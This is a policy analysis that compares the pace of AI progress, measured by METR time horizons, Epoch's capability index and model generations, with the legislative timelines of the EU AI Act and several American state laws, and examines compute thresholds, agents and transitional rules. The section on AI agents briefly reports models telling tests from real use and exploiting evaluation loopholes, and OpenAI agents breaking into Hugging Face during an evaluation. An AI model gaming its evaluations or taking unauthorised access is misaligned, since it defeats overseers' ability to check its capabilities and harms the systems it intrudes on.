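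Earlier that month METR had reported on progress inside Anthropic, after 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's best guess that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind that share, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgment. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, a doubling time fitted to models from before 2026 could already be too long.

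### What a doubling does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon describe how long a human would need for the tasks, not how long a model can work alone. METR notes that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. In a note on misreadings of these horizons (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

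A doubling also doesn't mean that a model is twice as useful. METR's human testers started each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that METR counts as two hours might take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes.

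Data from AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The contractors' slower pace could explain much of that difference, but probably not all of it.

Naam also uses OpenAI's figures for 80% success from June to October to argue that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the charts predict. The results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) look less discouraging at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% of those, and 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. These figures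 are one company's estimate of its own work, but they don't fit the view that progress stops outside benchmarks.

The link between a model's time horizon and its danger is even weaker. A horizon measures whether a model can finish a task, and METR treats whether it would try something catastrophic as a separate research question. Much of Opus 4.6's long horizon also came from a few problems in optimising machine-learning code, and its results on those show little about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

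Progress outside software may also be quite different. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even within OpenAI's research, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. One likely reason is that METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) identifies this as the setting where reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, works best.

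Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart provides almost no evidence on whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small and biased. That seems too strong. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so these results can't rule out slower progress on the kind of judgment that METR tested in November.

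Even within software, a doubling from one minute to two may not reflect the same improvement in the models as a doubling from eight hours to sixteen. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has units of constant size like the degrees on a thermometer.

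## How many model generations pass within one legislative cycle?

The AI Act took 1,929 days from its proposal to when most of it began to apply. In that time, OpenAI released two new flagship generations, GPT-4 and GPT-5, at least 18 models took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the longest time horizon doubled more than twelve times. California's SB 53 took 359 days from introduction to application. In that time, there was one new flagship generation, seven models took the ECI lead, and the longest time horizon doubled about three times.

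### The formula

Dividing a law's lead time by the average interval between generations gives a quick estimate:

N = L / D

Here L is the lead time, D is the interval, and N is the number of generations. If a generation means a capability doubling, D is the doubling time, and the measure grows by a factor of 2^N. For example, if a law takes 600 days and the measure doubles every 200 days, the measure doubles three times and reaches eight times its starting value.

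D must be the mean interval because multiplying the mean by the number of intervals gives the length of the whole period. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, a new model took the lead on the ECI every 52 days on average, and the median lead lasted 48 days.

The formula gives the wrong count if D changed during the legislative cycle. At one new leader every 52 days, the AI Act's 1,929 days would contain 37 new leaders, about twice as many as the index shows. The gap is partly because Epoch AI's public index has no scores for models from before 2023. It is also partly because GPT-4 led for so long that, at the later pace, almost seven models would have taken the lead in that time.

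Growth factors are more sensitive to errors in the doubling time, because N, the number of doublings, is an exponent. If N is 9.8 and the true doubling time is 10% shorter than assumed, N rises to 10.9 and the growth factor more than doubles.

For past dates, the better method is to list the models released between the two dates and compare the best model at the start with the best at the end, because this doesn't assume steady growth. Division is still necessary for future dates, but it can start from the latest measurement instead of the day the law was proposed.

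### Seven periods and four kinds of generation

The table shows the results of both methods. "(P)" marks a projection, used for periods that end on or after 1 January 2027. An asterisk marks a count that starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. Where the records column has two figures, the larger one also counts record-setting models released on the same day as a stronger model.

| Law and period | Days | Flagship generations | Record-setting models | ECI points | Doublings at 196.5 days each | Doublings from measured horizons |
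|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 1,198 | 1 | 5* | 3.8* | 6.1 | About 5 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to 2 August 2026 | 1,929 | 2 | 18 or 23* | 36.3* | 9.8 | At least 12.7 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to 2 December 2027 | 2,416 | 3 or 4 (P) | About 27* (P) | About 57* (P) | 12.3 (P) | About 17 (P) |
| EU AI Act, proposal to 2 August 2028 | 2,660 | 3 or 4 (P) | About 31* (P) | About 66* (P) | 13.5 (P) | About 19 (P) |
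| California SB 53, introduction to application | 359 | 1 | 7 or 9 | 12.4 | 1.8 | About 3 |
| Colorado, first bill to application of its replacement | 996 | 2 (P) | About 17 (P) | About 42 (P) | 5.1 (P) | About 10 (P) |
| New York RAISE Act, introduction to application | About 670 | 2 (P) | About 13 (P) | About 27 (P) | 3.4 (P) | About 6 (P) |

The flagship and record columns differ so much because a flagship generation is a far bigger step than a record, so the same progress can count as two generations in one column and 18 in the other. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the best ECI score rose by 24 points and ten models took the lead, the last of them GPT-5. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 3.6 hours, nearly six doublings.

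Each projection extends a recent rate from the last available data. For flagship generations, the AI Act's range depends on whether GPT-7 follows GPT-6 Astra after 13 months, like the last interval, or after 29, like the one before. For records, the projection adds one new leader every 52 days after 1 September 2026, when Epoch's list ends. That list is already out of date. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Fable 5.2 in its strongest setting led another index. For doublings, the projection starts from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and adds one every 130.8 days.

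Epoch AI extends its ECI trend only to 1 January 2027, when it expects the best score to be about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. Colorado's 42 points could therefore range from 39 to 49. The AI Act's later dates require a longer and less certain extension. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that pace, the figure for August 2028 would be 73 points instead of 66.

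Even this could be too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found a speed-up of 1.9 times at Anthropic on the company's own index. If the whole frontier had sped up as much from mid-2026, the AI Act's total for August 2028 would exceed 90 points. Public models show no such jump so far. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, the best score rose by about 15 points a year. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

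The projected doublings are probably the least certain figures in the table. They imply a horizon of about 400 hours by December 2027, far longer than METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

### The AI Act from April 2021 to August 2026

METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, fitted to models from 2019 to late 2025, covers nearly all of this period. The formula gives

1,198 / 196.5 = 6.1 doublings, or growth of about 70 times, by entry into force

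1,929 / 196.5 = 9.8 doublings, or growth of about 900 times, by 2 August 2026.

METR's measured horizons for early models, reproduced in *AI Doubling Rate*, are 8.9 seconds for GPT-3 (for which METR used a substitute) and 36.3 seconds for GPT-3.5. At the constant rate, the horizon would have grown 70-fold from 8.9 seconds to about ten minutes by the time the Act entered into force in August 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about five minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the ECI by August, may have had a longer one, so the constant rate was at most slightly too fast up to that point.

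The formula's growth rate was much too slow afterwards. Growth of 900 times would give a time horizon of 2.2 hours by August 2026, but Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Going from 8.9 seconds to 16 hours takes 12.7 doublings, or growth of about 6,500 times. The formula therefore underestimated growth by almost three doublings, even though METR had fitted the rate to most of the years in question.

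About one of those three doublings comes from the start of the period. When the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, GPT-3 was eleven months old and still the best model in METR's series. A smooth line between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 gives a horizon of 18 seconds for that month, twice GPT-3's actual 8.9 seconds. It makes sense to start from 18 seconds when measuring the trend and from 8.9 seconds when measuring what officials could have tried. The other two doublings come mostly from faster growth since 2024.

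A better use of the formula is to apply each rate only to the years it describes. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. With those rates, and METR's 130.8 days for 2026, the calculation becomes

985/210 + 366/185 + 365/135 + 213/130.8 = 11.0 doublings.

This is closer to the measured result than any single rate gets. The table shows how far off each single rate is, starting from GPT-3's 8.9 seconds.

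| Method | Doublings | Growth | Horizon in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days throughout (fitted since 2019) | 9.8 | 900 times | 2.2 hours |
| A different rate for each period | 11.0 | 2,000 times | 5 hours |
| 130.8 days throughout (fitted since 2023) | 14.7 | 27,500 times | 68 hours |
| 88.6 days throughout (fitted since 2024) | 21.8 | 3.6 million times | 8,900 hours |
| Measured | At least 12.7 | At least 6,500 times | At least 16 hours |

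If the length of tasks that models can complete had doubled every 88.6 days since 2021, models would by now complete tasks that take a person more than four years of full-time work. METR fitted that rate only to models released since 2024, so applying it from 2021 is a mistake. The mistake is easy to make because 88.6 days is among the most quoted figures for recent progress and the formula can be computed for any L and D.

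Some of the 12.7 doublings counted for the AI Act were also much easier than others. The easiest stretch in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, accounts for nearly four of them. The 6,500-fold growth in task length therefore overstates how much the models improved.

The ECI gives a better idea of when the change happened. The best score rose by 36.3 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5, and 32.5 of those points came after the Act entered into force. The index can't cover the first two years of the process, but Epoch AI's rough estimate of 8 points a year before April 2024 would add about 15 points for that period. Even then, well over half of the total gain would have come after lawmakers had finished the original text, during the two years they had set aside for preparation.

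In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) describes critics of the Act as saying that regulators are "forever one product cycle behind", and calls this account incomplete. "One" is correct if a product cycle means an OpenAI flagship generation and the count ends at entry into force, since GPT-4 was the only one in that period. By August 2026 the count was two. If a product cycle means a new leading model, the critics understate the gap, because the Act was at least five behind when it entered into force and at least 18 behind when most of it applied.

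### SB 53 from January 2025 to January 2026

SB 53 took just under a year to go from introduction to the start of its duties, and both the ECI and METR's tests cover that whole period. When Senator Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest ECI score, at 142.7. When the law's duties began on 1 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score, at 155.1, a gain of 12.4 points.

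Nine models beat every earlier release between those dates: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Of these, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 never led, because OpenAI released them on the same days as o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored higher. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only a quarter of a point, much less than the uncertainty in either score, so the count could easily be eight.

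The formula works well here. At one new leader every 52 days, 359 days should contain 6.9 new leaders, and the list has seven. The 52-day interval is based on 2024 to 2026, the same period as the law. The trend of 14 points a year would give a gain of just under 14 points, slightly more than the actual gain.

The time horizon is harder to determine at both the start and the end. At the start, the nearest values in METR's new series are five minutes for GPT-4o, released the previous May, and one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released seven weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. If the horizon rose steadily between those releases, it would have been 40 minutes on 7 January. At the end, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, which Cotra still treated as the longest measured when she made her forecasts in mid-January 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 before SB 53 applied,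 but METR did not add it to its record until February.

An increase from 40 minutes to 320 is eightfold, or three doublings. Using only models that METR measured within the period, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, gives 2.4 doublings. The formula gives 1.8 doublings at the long-run rate, 2.7 at the rate since 2023, and 4.1 at the rate since 2024. The rate since 2023 comes closest to both counts, though the 40-minute starting value is an estimate.

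These three doublings also count for more than three average doublings from the AI Act's period, because all of them lie above the 30-minute mark. SB 53 took less than a fifth of the time the AI Act needed to reach August 2026, but its period covers about a third of the ECI points gained since GPT-4.

Starting the count at SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor, or at the late amendment to SB 53 would change most of these numbers.

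| Start of the count, ending 1 January 2026 | Flagship generations | Record-setting models | ECI points | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | 1 | 13 or 16 | 28.9 | 6.5 |
| SB 53 introduced, January 2025 | 1 | 7 or 9 | 12.4 | About 3 |
| Transparency requirements added, July 2025 | 1 | 4 or 5 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Each of the three periods contains only one flagship generation, GPT-5, so the flagship count is the same for a 23-month process as for a six-month one. The counts in the other columns fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths when the process is measured from the latest start date instead of the earliest.

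### What changes the answer most

The AI Act's long timetable allows more tests of this kind. The table changes one choice at a time from a base case that runs from the proposal to 2 August 2026.

| Choice | Flagship generations | New leaders on the ECI | Doublings by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, at 196.5 days per doubling | 2 | 18 | 9.8 |
| Start at the white paper of February 2020 | 3 | At least 18 | 12.0 |
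| Start at the political deal of December 2023 | 1 | 17 | 4.9 |
| End at entry into force | 1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| End on 2 August 2028 (P) | 3 or 4 | About 31 | 13.5 |
| Count Anthropic's flagships instead of OpenAI's | 4 | 18 | 9.8 |
| Use 130.8 days per doubling | 2 | 18 | 14.7 |

The count depends more on the unit than on any plausible choice of start and end dates. With both dates fixed, counting new leaders instead of flagship generations multiplies the count by nine, or raises it from 2 to 23 if same-day records are included. Stopping in August 2028 instead of at entry into force makes the lead time 2.2 times as long, and starting at the white paper lengthens the base case by 22%.

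The choice of company can double the flagship count. Anthropic went from Claude 2 in July 2023 to its fifth generation in June 2026. Counting Claude 2, that is four new generations by version number, compared with OpenAI's two. OpenAI's count is also so small that a few days can change it. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. It therefore released one new flagship generation between the Act's proposal and the start of those duties, and none between the political deal and the start of those duties. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 a week earlier, the counts would have been two and one.

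The end date is also uncertain, because lawmakers can move it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) expected the Act to be fully effective by 2027. An end date of August 2027 gives 11.7 doublings. Lawmakers then postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028, which raised the count to 13.5 with no change in the pace of AI development.

For American laws, the choice of start date can affect the count more than the choice of end date. Colorado's replacement law takes 245 days from introduction to application, or 996 days if counted from the state's first bill. At METR's doubling time of 130.8 days, the shorter period covers 1.9 doublings and the longer one 7.6.

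An answer given as a growth factor depends most on the doubling time. METR's 95% interval for the long-run doubling time on its old tasks is 162 to 223 days. Over 1,929 days, that gives 8.7 to 11.9 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 400 to 3,800. Quoting the number of doublings is therefore safer than quoting the growth they imply.

### How short would a cycle have to be?

Setting N to 1 in the formula gives L = D, so a legislative cycle contains one model generation on average if it lasts as long as the interval between generations.

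| One generation | Length of cycle |
|---|---|
| One OpenAI flagship generation | 25 months on average, from 13 to 33 |
| An ECI gain as large as GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 20 months |
| One doubling of the time horizon | 131 days, or 89 to 197 depending on the years fitted |
| One new leader on the ECI | 52 days |

Several American laws fit within the interval between flagship models. SB 53, Texas's TRAIGA and Colorado's replacement law all go from introduction to application in under 13 months, less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The RAISE Act takes about 22 months, close to the average interval of 25. The AI Act's duties would have had to apply by spring 2023 to fit within that average, but Parliament had not yet agreed its position then.

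None of these laws went from introduction to application within one 131-day doubling. Colorado's replacement law was the fastest, and it took nearly two doublings. Some laws were signed within 131 days, TRAIGA in 100 and both of Colorado's in under 40, but nobody had to comply with them at that point. A law that applied within 131 days of its introduction would leave companies and regulators very little time to prepare, unless it made only a small change to rules they already followed.

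A new model takes the lead every 52 days, faster than almost any legislature could pass a law. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act under a deadline, took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. Five models took the lead in that time, and it would have been six if the Commission had published its proposal two days earlier, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

These lengths are averages, and the number of new leaders during any single bill depends partly on when it is introduced. A bill introduced the day after GPT-4's release could have taken eleven months without a new leader appearing on the index. If a bill had been introduced the day before Gemini 3 Pro's release, two new leaders would have appeared in just over three weeks.

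## What happened to laws whose subject changed while they were being made?

New models forced EU lawmakers to rewrite some parts of the AI Act but barely affected others. Between the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the political deal of December 2023, lawmakers produced at least four further versions of the rules on general-purpose models. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system barely changed over the same period. The same number of models came out while lawmakers worked on each provision, so that number can't explain the difference.

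American laws offer less evidence. Colorado replaced its law before it applied, but mostly because of objections to its cost.

### General-purpose models before ChatGPT

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) based its rules on what AI was used for and sorted those uses into four levels of risk. Recruitment software, for example, was high-risk because recruitment was on its list of high-risk uses. This works for a program sold for one purpose, but GPT-3, released the year before, could summarise job applications, write poems or answer customers, and OpenAI did not decide which. The proposal had no category for such a model. This gap existed from the start, and later models made it more serious.

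The Council noticed the problem within months. In late 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's meetings, drafted a new Article 52a to exempt general-purpose systems (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021). The reasoning was that such a system has no "intended purpose", so selling one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. A company that built the system into a recruitment product would be responsible for that product. The same draft used the phrase "generative AI systems", a year and a day before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

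France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed the exemption in May. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), a general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose would itself have to meet several of the requirements for high-risk systems. Its provider would have to manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and make the system suitably accurate and secure. The provider would also have to give companies that built on the system the information they needed to comply.

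Under the French draft, a provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether. A narrower opt-out survives in the Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus. If another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help it comply, unless the provider had clearly specified that nobody should use the system that way.

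The Council's final position kept general-purpose systems within the law but left the Commission to decide later, through implementing acts, how the requirements would apply to them. Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, objected that such a central question should not be left to the EU's administration.

The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but not in response to it. The member states' ambassadors had unanimously agreed on 18 November to send the text to ministers without any changes (Council of the EU, 2022).

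### What ChatGPT changed

| Date | Text | What it covered | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Specific uses of AI | No category for general-purpose AI |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | General-purpose systems | Exempt until someone gives one a regulated purpose |
| May 2022 | French draft | General-purpose systems that may have high-risk uses | Several high-risk requirements, with an opt-out |
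| December 2022 | Council position | The same systems | The Commission decides later how the requirements apply |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | "Foundation models" | Direct duties on developers, whatever the use |
| December 2023 | Political deal | General-purpose models | Basic duties for all, more for models with "systemic risk" |

Parliament agreed its position six and a half months after ChatGPT appeared. It borrowed the term "foundation model" from researchers at Stanford University, who had introduced it in 2021 for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Under Parliament's position, developers of these models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their data and register their models in an EU database. Developers whose models generated text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

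The deal kept the focus on models but divided them into two tiers. All providers must document their models. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The rapid spread of generative AI only partly explains why the Act covers general-purpose models. An introductory note to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links the two, but France had proposed including general-purpose AI 201 days before ChatGPT was released. The duties to write documentation and to help companies further down the supply chain also date from that period.

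The larger change after ChatGPT was in the reason for regulating. The French draft treated a general-purpose system as a risk because someone might use it to screen job applicants or patients. Under the 2023 texts, a model could be dangerous because of its own capabilities, even if nobody used it for anything on the high-risk list. The systemic-risk tier, the compute threshold and central enforcement are all based on that idea, and none of them was in the Council's 2022 position.

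Comparing the Council's 2022 text with Parliament's 2023 text exaggerates ChatGPT's effect, since the two institutions might have disagreed anyway. It is fairer to compare the Council's own positions over time. In late 2022 the Council was content to leave the details of a few borrowed requirements to the Commission. A year later, according to a note by the Council of the EU, its presidency told the member states that the new rules for models would need more centralised oversight, and proposed an AI Office to provide it. GPT-4 had also come out by then, so ChatGPT may not explain the whole change.

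The AI Act benefited from taking so long. If it had taken 17 months, the average for a law agreed at first reading, lawmakers would have finished in September 2022. The EU would then probably have had something like the French or Czech rules, and would have needed an amendment to cover the models it now regulates most closely.

### Why laws count computing operations

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations instead. That figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and SB 1047 used it too.

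These numbers are easier to picture as chips and days. A leading AI chip of 2023 managed roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them would reach the EU threshold in

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Reaching 10²⁶ would take ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

Training computation appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and a regulator can check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Capability tests can be run only once a model exists, and their results can conflict. Larger training runs had also tended to produce better models. The Act's recitals describe computation only as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

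Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's threshold was therefore slightly lower than the amount used to train the best model of 2023, while the American threshold was higher than the amount used for any model known at the time.

Three developments have since weakened the link between training computation and capability. The simplest is more efficient training. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. Between the deal in December 2023 and August 2026 it would have halved four times, so a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need about 6 × 10²³. A developer could then match the models that had worried lawmakers while staying far below the threshold.

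Another is the computation a model uses while answering. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models work through intermediate steps has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The EU and California both count the computation used for fine-tuning and similar work after the initial training, including training that teaches a model to reason, but not the computation the model then uses on each question. Two customers can therefore give the same model very different amounts of computation and get very different abilities from it without changing its legal status.

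The third works in the opposite direction. As chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them, more models cross a fixed threshold, including some far behind the frontier.

If Epoch AI's rough estimates of training computation are right, GPT-4.5 is above both the European threshold and the one in California's SB 53, while GPT-5 is above only the European one, although it is the more capable model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, but a model with GPT-5's training computation would not need one. OpenAI would still have to publish a general safety framework, because it has trained at least one model above the SB 53 threshold.

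The American threshold was meant for future models, yet it may have missed an important one sooner than the lower European threshold did. Under the European law, the Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. SB 53 uses its threshold as part of the definition of a frontier model, so the law doesn't cover a model below it, however capable.

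Whether an out-of-date threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch models that can do a particular kind of harm should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to catch only the few most advanced models, whose risks nobody knows yet, should rise as training runs grow. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary and mentions both algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency, which could justify moving it in different directions.

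Training computation still has some use as a measure. Bengio and colleagues also find that models continue to improve when developers use more of it for initial training. Regulators therefore still have reason to pay attention to a developer with a very large training run, but a small training run is weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2023.

### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using other programs and deciding what to do next. The Act's rules for general-purpose models suit agents fairly well, but its rules for high-risk systems suit them less well because those rules still depend on a system's intended purpose.

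Lawmakers considered the risks of agents before agents worked reliably. The *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft from the month of the deal, listed the effects of "interaction and tool use" among possible systemic risks, such as controlling physical systems and interfering with critical infrastructure. It also mentioned models that copy themselves or train other models. At the time, GPT-4 could reliably do only software tasks a few minutes long.

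The duty to evaluate such models has held up less well than the list of risks. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A provider could therefore run every required test and learn less than lawmakers expected.

The Act may also leave a gap before a model is released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If agents do something similar while running on a model that is not yet on the market, the Act's duties for general-purpose models may not apply.

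The high-risk rules have the problem Slovenia identified in 2021. A company might buy an agent for office work and use it to book flights on Monday, then a manager might ask it to rank forty job applicants on Tuesday. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the developer did not sell the agent specifically for either task. Under the Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. That rule is based on the assumption that someone decides to change the purpose, but a manager could change an agent's purpose in one sentence, probably without realising that this had legal consequences.

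The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and services, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This is practical when engineers choose the tools in advance, but an agent may find and use a new online service halfway through a task, when there is no time to sign an agreement. Lawmakers revised this article in the Omnibus but kept the requirement, with an exception for free and open-source tools.

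A new annex in the Omnibus mentions agents in a list of codes that define which kinds of AI system a certification body may assess. One code covers systems based on general-purpose models, and another covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Most current agents run on general-purpose models, so they seem to fit the first code, which would exclude them from the second. This is a minor problem because the codes affect only certification, but it suggests that in July 2026 lawmakers had still not settled what sort of system an agent is.

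### Older models and systems

The EU AI Act's *Article 111* gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time is meant to let suppliers adapt those models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The Omnibus did not change this rule for models.

OpenAI's o3-pro led the ECI on the cut-off date, so it has the extra two years to comply. GPT-5, released five days after the cut-off, had to comply immediately. By June 2026, eight newer models had taken the lead, and o3-pro's delayed duties were still more than a year away.

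Few of the models that lawmakers knew while drafting the Act will still be on sale by then.

| Model | Released | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | OpenAI has withdrawn the original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | Anthropic retired it in July 2025 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Anthropic retired it from general sale in January 2026 |
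| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Anthropic retired it in October 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it |

Anthropic sold the three Claude models for 16 to 24 months. The grace period is 24 months, so it works almost like an exemption for models that customers can use only through the developer's own service, because the developer has usually replaced them by the time the duties apply.

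Llama 3.1 405B is different because Meta published its weights, the internal values needed to run it. Meta released the model nine days before the Act entered into force and reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, which is above the EU threshold. Meta can't recall the copies, so this is probably the clearest example of a model from the drafting years that people will still be using in August 2027, three years after its release.

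Lawmakers did change the cut-off date for high-risk systems. A system on the market before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The 2024 text set the date at 2 August 2026. The amended article ties it to the start of the high-risk duties, which is 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

For products, lawmakers postponed the duties by one year but gave manufacturers two more years to qualify for the exemption. For example, a manufacturer might first sell a medical device with a high-risk AI component in September 2026. Under the 2024 text, the device would have missed the exemption by a month and been subject to the duties from August 2027. Under the amended text, it is exempt unless the manufacturer significantly changes the design.

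Recital 39 of the Omnibus widens the exemption further. A company that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off may keep selling other units of the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. Even so, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Large EU databases in areas such as migration have until the end of 2030. The Act's bans apply to old and new systems alike.

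Frequent model releases may limit the exemption's effect. A lift can keep the same control software for twenty years, but a recruitment service built on someone else's model may have to switch models within two, when the developer retires the old one. If that switch counts as a significant change in design, the service loses its exemption. Neither Article 111 nor recital 39 specifically addresses a change of the underlying model, so regulators or courts will probably have to decide. Companies that want to stay exempt could have a reason to keep using an old model, which might be less safe than its replacement.

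### Provisions that lasted

The April 2021 proposal already banned some uses of AI, including systems that manipulate people's behaviour through techniques they aren't aware of, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). It also set transparency rules for some lower-risk systems, according to the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021). Both kinds of rule survived into the final Act.

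Lawmakers' early amendments to the bans concerned whom to protect and had little to do with new technology. The Slovenian draft extended the ban on social scoring, which had covered only public authorities, to private companies. It also widened the ban on exploiting vulnerable people to cover those made vulnerable by their social or economic situation.

The duty to disclose AI interaction began on 2 August 2026. Mondaq (2026) lists recruitment chatbots and virtual assistants that answer candidates' questions among the systems it covers. In 2021, people could usually tell within a few sentences that they were talking to a chatbot. With one based on a current model they may not be able to, so the duty is more useful now than when the Commission wrote it. A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with AI if this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. As models get better at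 sounding human, it is obvious less often, so the duty applies to more conversations without an amendment.

The provisions that lasted refer to what happens to a person, such as being manipulated or mistaking a machine for a human, so their wording applies whether the system runs on GPT-3 or GPT-6. Those that became outdated refer to how much computation a capable model needs, or to whether developers sell AI for one purpose at a time. Such facts about the technology or the market go out of date sooner when progress is faster.

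China's rules fit the same pattern. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) uses them to show how quickly regulation can become obsolete. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, China issued rules on "deep synthesis" services, its term for technology that generates synthetic text, images and sound. New rules on "generative AI" took effect 263 days after the first rules were issued. The term "deep synthesis" had become dated, and Neuillé considers the basic provisions insufficient for such a widely used technology. But the requirement to label synthetic content lasted, and the 2023 rules refer providers to the 2022 rules for how to label images and video.

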